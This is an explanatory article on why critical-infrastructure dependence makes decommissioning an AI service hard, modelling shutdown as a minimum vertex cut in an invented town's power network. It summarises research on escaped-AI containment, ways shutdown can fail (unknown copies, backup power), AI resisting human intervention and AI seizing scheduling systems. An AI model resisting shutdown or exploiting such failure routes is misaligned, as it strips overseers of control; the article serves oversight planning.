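# Interdependence with critical infrastructure as a barrier to decommissioning AI

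## What does it mean to decommission an AI system that other services rely on?

Decommissioning an AI system means permanently taking it out of service in a planned way. This is routine for most software, but it is harder when critical infrastructure depends on the system. Critical infrastructure includes power, water, communications, hospitals and other services whose loss would endanger lives or the functioning of society. Shutting down the AI can interrupt these services if they use its output, or even if they only share a building or a power line with the machines that run it.

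In the invented town of Ostley, a company runs a large AI service in a rented server hall. The town's water utility uses the AI to work out, every few minutes, which pumps should run. The county rents space in the same building, from the same landlord, for the computers that send ambulances to emergency calls. One substation, which steps high-voltage electricity down for local use, feeds both the server hall and the town's hospital, and the AI is by far its largest load. If the authorities want to decommission the AI, how much Ostley loses depends on exactly what they switch off.

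### Levels of shutdown

In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), the journalist Peter Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch stops every machine. AI has no such switch, and "turning it off" can mean at least five things.

| Meaning | Who does it | What Ostley loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a process: ending one running task | The AI company or its customer | Automatic pump scheduling, if that is the task |
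| Withdrawing a model: no longer offering it to anyone | The AI company | Pump scheduling and every other local use of the model |
| Closing the facility | The operator of the building | The AI and emergency dispatch |
| Cutting power or network from outside | The electricity utility or the network providers | The AI and emergency dispatch, and the hospital's mains supply too if the utility switches off the whole substation |
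| Retiring every copy, wherever it runs | Everyone who holds a copy | Every use of the model, while dispatch and the hospital carry on |

These steps cannot be ranked on a single scale from mild to severe. Retiring every copy removes the model everywhere but does not disrupt Ostley's ambulances or hospital. Closing the building shuts down emergency dispatch and may leave the same model running in the next county.

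In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) arrange similar steps as a series of escalating responses to an AI that has escaped its operators' control. The responses begin with monitoring, followed by revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility and forcibly disconnecting it from the network. The last is disconnection from the electricity grid, which they call the least precise and costliest measure. They also give a reason why each response might fail. For example, copies of the model may already run on machines the developer does not control, or backup power may keep a data centre running after the utility cuts it off. Nearly all of these reasons concern failing to stop the AI, whereas the problem in Ostley is that stopping the AI also disrupts other services.

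*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, addresses this problem more directly. At each level, an action can be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect one chip, for example, or an entire data centre. Broader actions may do more collateral damage, meaning harm to services other than the targeted AI system. The guide advises officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. Whether a narrow mechanism exists may depend on how an electrician wired the building years earlier. In Ostley, the operator can cut power to the AI's machines and leave the dispatch computers running if the two are on separate breakers, but not if they share one.

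Another reason that retiring every copy is hard is the spread of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", but that a global one would be almost impossible. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers who publish their weights, or lose them to a leak, cannot decommission the systems that other people build from them.

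### Suspension, emergency shutdown and decommissioning

Shutdowns also differ in how long they last and how much warning comes first. A temporary suspension ends with a restart, so Ostley's water utility only needs to manage without the system for some hours or days. An emergency shutdown is a fast stop, ordered because someone judges continued operation dangerous, and it may come without warning. Decommissioning leaves time to prepare, but it is permanent, so whatever replaces the system has to work indefinitely.

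A suspension becomes permanent if engineers cannot make the system safe to restart. The utility must then rely for years on its fallback, running the service by hand or with simpler equipment, though its staff may have planned to do so only for a weekend.

AI developers already withdraw models routinely. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) draws on the retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, which give a shutdown date for each model and recommend a replacement. Because customers move to the replacement, they never have to run their services without AI. A long record of smooth retirements is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if no replacement were available.

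Organisations can still depend on an AI system after they have finished withdrawing it. *AI Debris* (2026), on the problems that failed AI systems leave in organisations, lists workflow dependencies among the things that persist after a model is gone or a contract has ended. In Ostley, the people who once scheduled the pumps may have retired, and the utility may have rewritten its procedures around the AI's output. Official guidance covers part of this problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations in its risk framework to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, and tells them in its companion guidance on generative AI to consider dependencies between upstream and downstream systems.

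Halting the development of new AI is different from decommissioning an existing system. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that restraints on development ideally let existing systems keep running, because this reduces the material and political burden. Such a halt would affect Ostley's pumps, ambulances and hospital only if the existing system itself later turned out to be the danger.

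### Three kinds of entanglement

We can draw Ostley's systems as what mathematicians call a graph, with a dot for each component (the substation, the server hall, the AI service, the dispatch computers, the pumps and the hospital) and an arrow from each component to whatever it needs to work. Each arrow is a dependency. One runs from the AI service to the server hall, and another from the server hall to the substation. If the electricity utility also relied on the AI to run the substation, the AI and the power supply would be interdependent, meaning that each would depend on the other.

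Some components are protected, meaning that the authorities may not remove them, or can do so only by causing serious harm, because an essential service needs them. The server hall, for example, is protected until the county moves the computers that ambulances depend on elsewhere. Shutting down the AI therefore means cutting it off without removing any protected component.

Infrastructure can get in the way of decommissioning an AI system because a service needs what the AI produces. At Ostley's water utility, for example, the pumps still have power and turn after the AI is shut down, but nobody has worked out which ones to run. The remedy is a fallback, such as an older control program or staff who know how to schedule pumps and practise doing it.

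Emergency dispatch and the hospital don't use the AI, but they could lose service when it is shut down because they share equipment with it. Practice at scheduling pumps won't help them. Separating them from the AI requires a second site for the dispatch computers, a breaker for each tenant, and another power line to the hospital. An official who checked only a list of the AI's customers before ordering a shutdown would find the water utility but miss emergency dispatch and the hospital.

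Removing the AI can also disturb the infrastructure that supplies it. An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, so if a very large load disappears within a second, the voltage may jump for everyone else nearby. Fallbacks and separate buildings do little to prevent this. The remedy is to reduce the load in steps agreed with the grid operator, which works well for a planned decommissioning but is difficult in an emergency shutdown because there is little time.

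Ostley is simpler than any real town, and how much real services rely on AI is an empirical question whose answer varies by sector.

### From steam engines to linked agents

The worry is much older than AI. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery. In the chapters called *The Machines*, the narrator translates the treatise that led them to do it. Its author argues that if all machines vanished at once, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of how to make more machines, "we should become extinct in six weeks". He accepts that this rules out complete destruction, but argues that people should destroy as many machines as they can do without, and quickly, because the suffering will be worse if they wait.

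Butler's remark about steam is the most relevant to this problem. He argues in *The Machines* that suddenly withdrawing steam power would bring "a general breakup and time of anarchy" rather than a return to society as it was before steam, because the population has grown on the strength of the machines and could not feed itself without them. Butler was writing satire, and the passage proves nothing about AI, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Ostley may have scheduled its pumps by hand for fifty years before it bought the AI service. If the town has since doubled in size, the old method may no longer be enough, even if someone remembers it.

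Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat shutdown as an engineering problem. They argue that defining it as the point at which a system stops exerting control over its surroundings could be extremely unsafe if the system is driving a car or flying an aircraft. People generally want a handoff instead, in which the system safely passes control to humans or other AI systems. This aim is close to what engineers call a safe state, in which a stopped system causes no further harm. A handoff to several people is harder because those who take over from, for example, an automated air traffic control system have to coordinate with one another as well as with the machine.

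Stopping many linked agents at once is harder still. Critch and Krueger describe two ways it can go wrong. First, a shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when all of them follow it together, just as a hospital that can manage without one sick doctor could not manage if every doctor were absent on the same day. Second, most of the agents may stop while a few continue with actions that are safe only when the others are running. Their example is a pilot who takes off as usual while air traffic controllers around the world are on strike. They offer no solution and leave even the choice of research directions to others.

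In March 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a two-year project on withdrawing AI from military use. UNIDIR's *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) explains that software does not wear out as a vehicle does, so somebody has to decide when to retire it. The project will also study repurposing as a form of decommissioning. This is a looser sense of the word than lasting withdrawal, because a repurposed system may keep many of its old connections. UNIDIR adds that civil and military users increasingly share AI technology and the infrastructure behind it, which affects when and how anyone can withdraw a system. So far UNIDIR has posed questions for the project but reported no findings.

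In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching an AI off works well in many settings, such as when a model runs on known machines. But they note that the argument for an off switch assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard. Ostley's authorities may fully meet the first two conditions, since they know that the AI is dangerous and which building it is in. Their problem is the hazard that shutting it down would create.

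Sienicki and Sienicki add that practical control depends on whether people can observe the system's behaviour, locate the process responsible, and isolate the right components, and whether they have real authority to intervene. It also depends on how far important functions rely on the system and whether independent fallback capacity exists. They do not claim to measure these conditions or combine them into a score, and they have no data on how often each one fails. They also note that the usual advice to build in redundancy helps in both a breakdown and a shutdown only if the fallback does not share the fault. A second copy of the AI service at another site would keep Ostley's pumps running through a breakdown, but in a shutdown it would have to be switched off too.

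### Resistance is a separate obstacle

Much of the political debate concerns AI systems that might resist their own shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, justifies kill switches partly on the ground that AI systems may "resist human intervention". Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen quote the phrase in a Washington Examiner article opposing the idea, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Critch and Krueger treat corrigibility as a research problem distinct from safe handoff.

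Interdependence remains an obstacle even when the AI is passive. If Ostley's AI does nothing to protect itself, closing the building will still cut off emergency dispatch, so people are reluctant to act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, describes controllers who recognise that a system should go offline but are unwilling to act because critical services have come to depend on it.

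Making an AI perfectly obedient does not solve the problem either, and can even cause it. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI that manages a city's electricity grid and shuts down because a single person decides it should, after which many people could suffer or die. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI whose designers have made shutting itself down its top goal, then confined it so that it cannot easily do so. Meanwhile, it does useful work for people. If it finds a way to shut down, everyone who relies on it loses it without notice.

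## How can a shutdown be described as cutting a network?

An AI service in a data centre keeps running as long as at least one unbroken route connects it to a power source. To shut it down from outside, authorities have to break every such route. Finding the least disruptive way to do this is a standard mathematical problem called the minimum vertex cut. The mathematics dates from the 1950s, but nobody appears to have published a model that applies it to AI shutdown. The closest published idea is probably the advice in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) to contain an escaped AI by targeting the infrastructure it depends on, such as data centres, networks and power supplies. Describing the shutdown as a cut makes it possible to compare how much disruption different targets would cause.

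### A network with two cuts

This example uses an invented network slightly larger than Ostley's. The source, S, stands for all the energy from outside, both grid electricity and generator fuel. It feeds a substation, A, and a generator, G, on the AI company's site. Each of these can power either of two server halls, H1 and H2, and either hall can run the AI service, T. The arrows follow the power from supplier to user, so they point the opposite way from the dependency arrows in the drawing of Ostley.

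Each component has a weight, which measures the resources the authorities need to switch it off and keep it off, in any unit they choose. Substation A has a weight of 3, generator G has 2, hall H1 has 6 and hall H2 has 4. S and T are unweighted because the authorities cannot remove them. S is the entire outside energy supply, and T is the service they want to stop but cannot stop directly. They would not need to cut the network if the developer could reliably end the service with a command.

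In *Branch-and-price strikes back for the k-vertex cut problem*, Ciccarelli, Furini and colleagues (2026) define a vertex cut as a set of vertices (the points in a graph) whose removal leaves the network in at least two disconnected pieces. This definition is too broad for a shutdown, because isolating the lights in the car park would count. The definition needed here fixes two points, S and T, in advance. A set of other components is a cut if every path from S to T passes through at least one of them. The cost of a cut is the sum of its members' costs, and the minimum vertex cut is the one with the lowest total.

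Four paths lead from S to T, since power can go through either A or G and then through either hall. Removing A and G breaks all four at a cost of 5, while removing H1 and H2 does so at a cost of 10. Any other pair leaves a path open. For example, if the authorities remove A and H1, the generator can still power H2. If they remove only A, the generator can still power both halls, which is the backup-power problem that Colgan and colleagues describe. On these numbers, the authorities should cut the power supply rather than the halls.

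### Finding the cheapest cut

Four components give only 16 possible sets to check, but 40 give more than a trillion. Mathematicians avoid this search by calculating how much could flow from S to T if each component could carry only as much as its cost.

Everything that flows from S to T has to pass through every cut between them, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. In *Maximal Flow Through a Network* (1956), Ford and Fulkerson proved what is now called the max-flow min-cut theorem, which states that the largest possible flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut.

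Their theorem limits what each arc, or arrow, can carry, but here the limits belong to the components. *Applications of Flows and Cuts*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois, explains a fix that the two mathematicians proposed in 1962, usually called vertex splitting. Each component becomes two points, an in-copy where everything arrives and an out-copy where everything leaves. A single arc runs from the in-copy to the out-copy, with a capacity equal to the component's cost. The substation, A, becomes A-in and A-out, joined by an arc of capacity 3. The arc that ran from A to H1 now runs from A-out to H1-in.

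The arcs between components get unlimited capacity because the authorities are choosing which components to switch off, not which cables to cut. A cut with finite capacity can therefore use only the arcs inside components, and cutting the arc from A-in to A-out represents removing A. *Faster Algorithms for Global Minimum Vertex-Cut in Directed Graphs* (2025) states that, in networks with one-way arcs like this one, the minimum vertex cut in the original network has the same capacity as the minimum arc cut in the split network, and that this capacity equals the maximum flow.

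We can find the maximum flow by sending as much as possible along one path at a time. The path through A and H1 can carry 3 units, which fills A, and the path through G and H2 can carry 2, which fills G. Nothing more can leave S, so the maximum flow is 5. A and G are the full components that block any further flow, and together they form the minimum cut. In larger networks, an early choice of path can block a better one, so the full method also lets later steps undo part of an earlier step by sending flow back.

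The flow also proves that 5 is the lowest possible cost. Anyone can check this by confirming that 5 units fit through the network, without listing the alternative cuts. This could help a court or regulator judge whether a shutdown order was the least costly one available.

This problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The method in *Applications of Flows and Cuts* takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of components times the number of arrows. A network with 10,000 components and 50,000 arrows would need about 500 million steps, which a computer can complete in seconds.

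Newer methods are even faster on large networks. Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, gave an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of arrows alone. Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs*, found a simpler one that is nearly as fast as possible when most components are linked to each other. They published a complete program for it but call the program "not at all practical". Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak (2026), in *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs*, extended this work to flows with a price per unit. A town's infrastructure is small enough for the older methods, so the hard part is drawing the network correctly.

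The first large application of these ideas was a plan for a forced shutdown. According to Schrijver's *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012), Ford and Fulkerson got the problem from T. E. Harris, who had worked on it with a retired general, F. S. Ross. Harris and Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force in 1955 about the rail network of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They wanted to find where to cut it, which the military calls interdiction. Their model had 44 points and 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut with the same capacity, which meant that no larger flow or smaller cut was possible. The study of how best to disrupt a network with limited resources is still called network interdiction.

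### When no permitted cut exists

Suppose that substation A also feeds a hospital, and that the law forbids switching it off. We can represent this in the split network by giving A's inner arc unlimited capacity. *Three-Terminal Reachability-Preserving Minimum Node Cut* (Duan, 2026) does the same for vertices that nobody may delete. Now 6 units can flow through A to H1 and 4 through A to H2, so the maximum flow rises to 10. Shutdown is still possible by closing both halls, but this minimum permitted cut has a capacity of 10, twice that of the minimum cut before A was protected.

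Next, the county installs its emergency dispatch computers in H2, and H2 becomes protected as well. The path from S through A and H2 to T now consists entirely of protected components, so no permitted action can break it. In the split network, the flow along this path has no limit, so no cut has a finite cost.

A permitted cut exists if and only if every path from source to target contains at least one unprotected component. If every path does, removing all the unprotected components at once is a cut, though perhaps an expensive one. If some path contains only protected components, it survives every permitted action. An engineer can check this without any cost estimates by deleting all the unprotected components from the drawing and seeing whether S still connects to T.

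The location of the protected components matters more than their number. If A and G are both protected, the authorities can still close the halls for 10, and if H1 and H2 are both protected, they can still cut the power for 5. But protecting one power supply and one hall makes the shutdown impossible, and four of the six possible pairs are of this kind. The bodies that create such a pair may never have spoken to each other. The utility connected the hospital to A and the county rented space in H2, and either decision alone would have left the shutdown possible.

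The textbook chapter *Flows in Networks* notes that a path whose arcs all have infinite capacity would allow arbitrarily large flows, but sets the case aside because "such networks do not arise in practice". This is reasonable for pipes and railways, which always have physical limits. In a shutdown, however, infinite capacity represents a prohibition on cutting an arc, and a town can prohibit cutting every arc along a path without noticing.

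Requiring certain services to stay connected to each other after the cut is a stronger condition than protecting components, and it makes the minimum cut much harder to find. Duan proves this for two services and one target.

### Counting the damage

Few prohibitions are absolute. Authorities might switch off a hospital's mains supply if the alternative were bad enough, so it is often more realistic to give the harm a finite weight than to forbid the cut. *On weighted graph separation problems and flow-augmentation* (2022) points out that an infinite weight is equivalent to any weight larger than the budget. In a shutdown, the budget is the most harm the authorities will accept, and a protected component is one whose removal would exceed it.

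Suppose that cutting off the hospital does damage of 100 and stopping emergency dispatch does damage of 30, in the same units as the switching costs. We can add each amount to the cost of the component that causes the damage, which raises A's cost to 103 and H2's to 34, and then solve the problem as before.

| Damage counted | Removing A and G | Removing H1 and H2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
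| Hospital 100, dispatch 30 | 105 | 40 |
| The same, after dispatch moves out of H2 | 105 | 10 |
| The same, but the hospital gets its own supply and dispatch stays | 5 | 40 |

An official who ranked the options by effort would choose to cut the power, which does more than twice as much harm as closing the halls. If a shutdown ever becomes necessary, having already moved dispatch to another building would reduce the harm from closing the halls by 30, to 10.

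The damage figures are invented, and real ones would be rough, but the choice between the cuts may not depend closely on them. The total for cutting the power is 5 plus the damage to the hospital, and the total for closing the halls is 10 plus the damage to dispatch. Closing the halls is better whenever the damage to the hospital exceeds the damage to dispatch by more than 5. If the damage to dispatch is 30, the authorities would make the same choice whether they estimated the damage to the hospital at 40 or at 400. The estimates matter much more when officials decide whether to shut the AI down at all, because they must then weigh the total against the danger of leaving it on.

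This method suits services that share equipment with the AI, since different cuts affect different equipment. Ostley's water utility loses the AI's output whichever cut the authorities choose. If that loss does damage of 20, it adds 20 to the damage from every cut and doesn't change how the cuts rank. The calculation leaves out the disturbance to the grid when a large load suddenly disappears.

### How finely to draw the components

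No permitted cut exists when A and H2 are protected, but this result depends on treating H2 as a single component. Suppose the operator's software can stop the AI in H2 and leave the dispatch machines running. H2 is then two components, the AI's machines and the dispatch machines. Of these, only the dispatch machines are protected, and no path to the AI runs through them. The authorities can therefore remove the barrier by stopping the AI's machines in H2 for 4 and closing H1 for 6, which brings the total cost back to 10.

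The two groups of machines probably still share cooling and switchgear. We can draw this shared equipment as a third component that supplies both groups and is protected because dispatch needs it. Adding it does not change the cut, because every path from the shared equipment to the AI still passes through the AI's own machines.

Whether to divide H2 depends on whether the software can be trusted. In an ordinary decommissioning it probably can. In an emergency where the AI may have taken control of the system that assigns work to machines, the authorities might not rely on any command that passes through it. H2 is then a single component again, unless the AI's machines have their own breaker. The same building may therefore need two drawings, one for a planned withdrawal and one for an emergency. In each, the components are the smallest units that somebody can reliably switch off separately.

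Harris and Ross faced the same choice with railways. As Schrijver recounts, they decided that using every junction as a point would make the network too detailed for planning air attacks on a region. Ross suggested making each point a railway division, which was a small administrative district, and having each link stand for all the track between two neighbouring divisions. A network this coarse would be a poor guide to shutting down an AI, because it would put the hospital, the halls and the substation in the same point.

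A drawing that is too coarse can make a possible shutdown look impossible. If it includes every dependency and treats a component as protected when any part of it is, it can't make an impossible shutdown look possible, because any cut in the coarse drawing also works in the detailed one if the authorities remove every part of each component they chose. Officials who find no permitted cut should therefore look inside the protected components before concluding that the AI cannot be stopped.

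A component can sometimes be weakened without being removed, for example by limiting the power that a hall may draw. *Vertex Downgrading to Minimize Connectivity* (Aissi, Chen and Ravi, 2019) calls this downgrading. Downgrading a vertex makes the arcs attached to it easier to cut, and downgrading the vertices at both ends of an arc can make that arc easier still to cut. The paper shows that a computer can quickly determine whether a given budget is enough to sever the connection completely. If the budget is too small, finding the best partial result is much harder. The paper's algorithm may spend up to four times the budget, and the connection it leaves may be up to four times as strong as the best achievable. An official with limited means may thus find it easier to learn whether they can afford a complete stop than to work out how to get as close to one as possible.

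### Several needs at once

The description so far assumes that the AI needs only power. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (2025), an assessment of how vulnerable American data centres are to natural hazards and power outages, lists continuous power, air conditioning and internet connectivity as a data centre's most critical systems. If an AI service needs both power and a network connection, the authorities can stop it by cutting off either one, so they can find the minimum cut for each and choose the smaller.

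This can make a shutdown possible even when the power cannot be cut. Suppose that A and H2 are both protected, so no permitted cut of the power exists, but all the AI's traffic passes through two routers that serve nobody else and cost 3 and 4 to remove. The authorities can then stop the service at a total cost of 7 without affecting the hospital or dispatch. When an AI depends on several supplies in this way, interdependence rules out a shutdown only if every supply has a fully protected path.

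A hall that has lost its network connection still has power, however, so its machines can go on computing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* accepts this during containment, when an AI may survive as long as it cannot operate freely. Decommissioning also requires switching off the machines, but once the AI is isolated, the authorities have time to move dispatch out of H2 first.

Finding one cut for power and another for the network, then choosing the one with the lower weight, does not always give the best answer. Suppose each hall has its own power feed and its own network link. In H1, cutting the feed has a weight of 1 and cutting the link has a weight of 5. In H2, the weights are reversed. Cutting power to both halls has a total weight of 6, and so does cutting both network links. Cutting the power to H1 and the network to H2 has a total weight of only 2. Maximum flow does not find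 this combination because it treats every route as an alternative and cannot represent a hall's need for both power and a network link.

*Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) represents dependencies with graphs that distinguish needing all of several things from needing any one of them. Finding the minimum-weight cut in such a graph is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The paper's tool nevertheless solved test networks with thousands of components in seconds. When a system needs several things at once, the calculation therefore requires different software but can still be feasible for a network of realistic size.

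### What the calculation takes for granted

All these results assume that the drawing shows every dependency. If an old, unrecorded cable also connects H2 to a second substation, removing A and G will not stop the AI. If a clinic missing from the drawing draws power from G, the cut will do more harm than calculated. Harris and Ross had similar doubts about their data. Schrijver quotes their view that estimating the capacity of a single railway line was "largely an art" best left to specialists. They also rejected a more exact method, partly because they could not get data accurate enough to justify it.

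The calculation also assumes that no copies of the AI run elsewhere. Known copies are easy to add. If a third hall in another county has its own power supply and costs 5 to close, it forms a separate path from S to T, and every cut must include the hall or its supply. But authorities cannot cut a path they don't know about. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping one instance of a distributed system ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that instance or can be interrupted too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) states that it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible once an AI has spread widely across personal computers. Vertex cuts are therefore most useful for large systems that can run only in a few identifiable places.

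The model gives each component its own fixed cost. Suppose the county keeps a spare set of dispatch computers in H1. Closing either hall alone does no damage to dispatch, but closing both does damage of 30. No pair of separate costs can express this, since each would have to be zero and their sum would have to be 30. Damage also depends on how long a shutdown lasts. A hospital may manage for some hours on its own generator, so cutting off its supply for an hour might do almost no harm, while cutting it off for a week might do a great deal.

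Finally, the model does not include repairs to what the authorities have cut. After they remove A and G, the AI company could rent a mobile generator and restart H2 within days. A one-day cut may be enough to contain an emergency, but decommissioning needs a cut that lasts for years. This could favour closing the halls even where cutting the power is cheaper at first, because a generator is much easier to replace than a building full of specialised computers.

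## How hard is it to find a cut that keeps essential services running?

The difficulty depends on how the authorities specify what they want to protect. If they forbid the removal of certain components, the ordinary minimum-cut calculation still finds a minimum cut quickly. If they instead require certain services to stay supplied, no known method finds a minimum cut quickly in every network.

A cut can leave every protected component in place and still stop an essential service. In the worked network, outside power (S) reaches server halls H1 and H2 through substation A or generator G, and either hall can run the AI service (T). Suppose the network also includes a clinic that gets its power only through G, and the clinic is the only protected component. Removing A and G costs 5 and leaves the clinic in place but without power. Closing H1 and H2 costs 10 and keeps the clinic's power on. An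 official who checked only whether a cut removes protected components would remove A and G, because that costs less.

The authorities can correct this by protecting G as well, since the clinic has no other source. But suppose the clinic can also draw power from B, a small substation that costs 1 to remove and feeds H2 but not H1. The clinic now needs only one of G and B. If the authorities keep G, they must close both halls, at a cost of 10. If they keep B, they can remove A and G and close H2, at a cost of 9. Protecting both G and B would rule out this cheaper plan. Protecting neither would let the authorities remove A, G and B for 6, but the clinic would lose power again.

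### Keeping two points connected while cutting off a third

*On the Connectivity Preserving Minimum Cut Problem* (Duan and Xu, 2013) introduced the general form of this problem. In one of its examples, which resembles a shutdown, a contaminated part of a network has to be separated from critical parts that must stay connected to each other.

Duan studies the version with three fixed points, s1, s2 and t, in a network whose links work in both directions. These three points cannot be removed, and every other component has a weight of zero or more. The task is to find the set of components with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects t from both s1 and s2 but keeps s1 and s2 connected to each other. In the example, s1 is the outside power supply, s2 is the clinic and t is the AI service.

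It is still easy to check whether any such cut exists, though finding the minimum one is hard. If none of the components that supply the AI directly is protected, an engineer can delete them all from the drawing and see whether the clinic still has a route to its power. In the example, these components are H1 and H2, and the clinic keeps its power without them.

Duan shows that the only hard part is choosing which route to keep. For a given route P, let f(P) be the lowest cost of a cut that separates t from every component on P without removing any of them. Computing f(P) is an ordinary minimum-cut problem. The lowest possible cost overall is the smallest value of f(P) among all routes from s1 to s2 that avoid t, a result called the path-separator identity. In the example, f(P) is 10 for the route through G and 9 for the route through B. Trying every route would always find the best cut,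 but a supply line with 40 stages and two alternatives at each stage has more than a trillion routes.

### Why no fast exact method is likely

Duan proves that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve Independent Set, another problem with no known fast method. Independent Set is the problem of deciding whether a host who knows n people, some of whom have quarrelled with each other, can invite at least K of them without inviting any two who have quarrelled.

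The proof turns the guest list into a network. A road from s1 to s2 has one stretch for each quarrel. Each stretch has two parallel lanes, one for each person in the quarrel, and each lane crosses a bridge with a removal weight of 0. Each person also has a relay, with a removal weight of 1, that links the target, t, to all of that person's bridges.

To keep s1 and s2 connected, the planner must leave at least one bridge standing in every stretch of road. But a standing bridge also connects the road to t unless the planner removes the relay of the person the bridge belongs to. So if a person's relay remains, the planner must have removed all of that person's bridges. Two people whose relays remain cannot have quarrelled with each other, because their stretch would then have no bridge left. The people whose relays remain therefore form a valid guest list, and the cut that removes the fewest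 relays gives the longest list.

Suppose Ben has quarrelled with both Ann and Cara, who get along with each other. The planner removes Ben's relay at a cost of 1 and Ann's and Cara's bridges at no cost. Ben's bridges keep the road open, and the host invites Ann and Cara. In general, a cut that costs at most n − K exists exactly when the host can invite at least K people.

Even a good approximation to the best cut may be hard to find. Duan and Xu proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a cut within a factor of some constant times log n of the optimum, where n is the number of components. If P equaled NP, every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, which most experts doubt. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Duan and Xu also ruled out a guarantee within any fixed power of log n.

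### What an approximate answer is worth

Duan gives a fast method whose answer costs at most about √n times the optimum. It uses ordinary minimum cuts to choose a promising route, without trying them all:

1. For each component v, find λ(v), the cost of the cheapest cut that separates the target from v alone.
2. Give each component a share, y(v), so that the shares in any group add up to no more than the cost of separating the target from the whole group. Among all the ways to do this, choose the one that makes the product of the shares as large as possible.
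3. Treat λ(v) × y(v) as the length of component v, and find the shortest route from s1 to s2.
4. Protect every component on that route and find the ordinary minimum cut.

The shares are needed because one cut can separate the target from many components at once, so adding up λ(v) along a route would count the same cut several times. Duan proves that the size of the smallest cut that keeps a given route is at least the square root of the route's length, and at most √n times that square root. The shortest route therefore needs a cut at most √n times as large as the best route does.

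In a network of 10,000 components, √n is 100, so if the best cut does 10 units of damage, the method might return one that does 1,000. A guarantee this loose would not help an official decide whether a shutdown is worth the harm.

The cut found for a particular network may be much better than the guarantee, and the planner can check this by comparing it with the ordinary minimum cut, which ignores the clinic. The ordinary minimum cut never has a greater total weight than the best cut that spares the clinic. If the ordinary minimum is 900 and Duan's method returns a cut with a weight of 1,000, that weight is at most about 11% above the best possible.

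The best set of links to cut is easier to approximate than the best set of components to remove. *An O(log n)-Approximation for Three-Terminal Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut* (Duan, 2026) gives a fast method for networks with two-way links. The cut it finds is within a factor of a constant times log n of the optimum. When n is 10,000, its natural logarithm is only about 9, although the constant could be large.

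Cutting links can also remove the conflict. If G has a separate breaker for each line, the authorities can disconnect the two halls from G and leave the clinic connected.

### Hard problems on real networks

NP-completeness describes how a method performs on the hardest possible networks, and a real town's network may be much easier. If a hospital has only two possible feeds, the planner can run the ordinary calculation once for each. Ten such hospitals give 1,024 combinations, which a computer could work through in about an hour at a few seconds each, but thirty would give more than a billion.

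The network's layout can also make the problem easier. Duan and Xu consider planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing. If s1 and s2 both lie on the outer edge of such a drawing, the planner needs to consider only two routes, one each way around the edge. The planner finds the ordinary minimum cut with each route protected in turn, then uses the smaller of the two cuts.

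Short supply chains also make the problem easier. *Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut* (Duan, 2026) studies one-way links, which suit a network of suppliers and users. In networks without loops, one method finds a cut at most h times the size of the best one, where h is the largest number of points on any route to the protected service from which supplies could also reach the target. This bound holds because the best cut separates the target from every point on the surviving route, so separating the target from any one of those points cannot require a larger cut. If h is 4, the method's cut is at most four times the size of the best one, however large the rest of the network is. Duan's proof is about cutting links, but vertex splitting extends it to removing components.

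Programs for solving similar problems have had mixed results. Barrère and colleagues' tool was fast even on large test networks. *Security Decisions for Cyber-Physical Systems based on Solving Critical Node Problems* (Otto, Grüttemeier and Specht, 2024) reports less success with a real factory network of 288 devices. Each program had ten minutes to choose the best devices to isolate during a cyberattack. A standard optimisation program found no answer, and one that tried every combination could handle no more than three removals. This problem differs from keeping one clinic supplied because it counts connections between all pairs of devices, but the results show that even a moderately sized network can be too hard to solve exactly in an emergency.

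A surviving route is necessary but may not be enough. The line from B to the clinic may be too weak to carry everything the clinic needs, or the extra load may overload B and start a cascade of failures.

### When the authorities cannot afford a complete cut

Suppose the authorities have a budget of 4 in the original worked network, without B or the clinic. The full cut requires 5, so they have to work out how far they can reduce the AI's power with 4. Research on network interdiction treats this as a game in which one side removes parts of the network within a budget, and the other then reroutes as much as it can through what is left.

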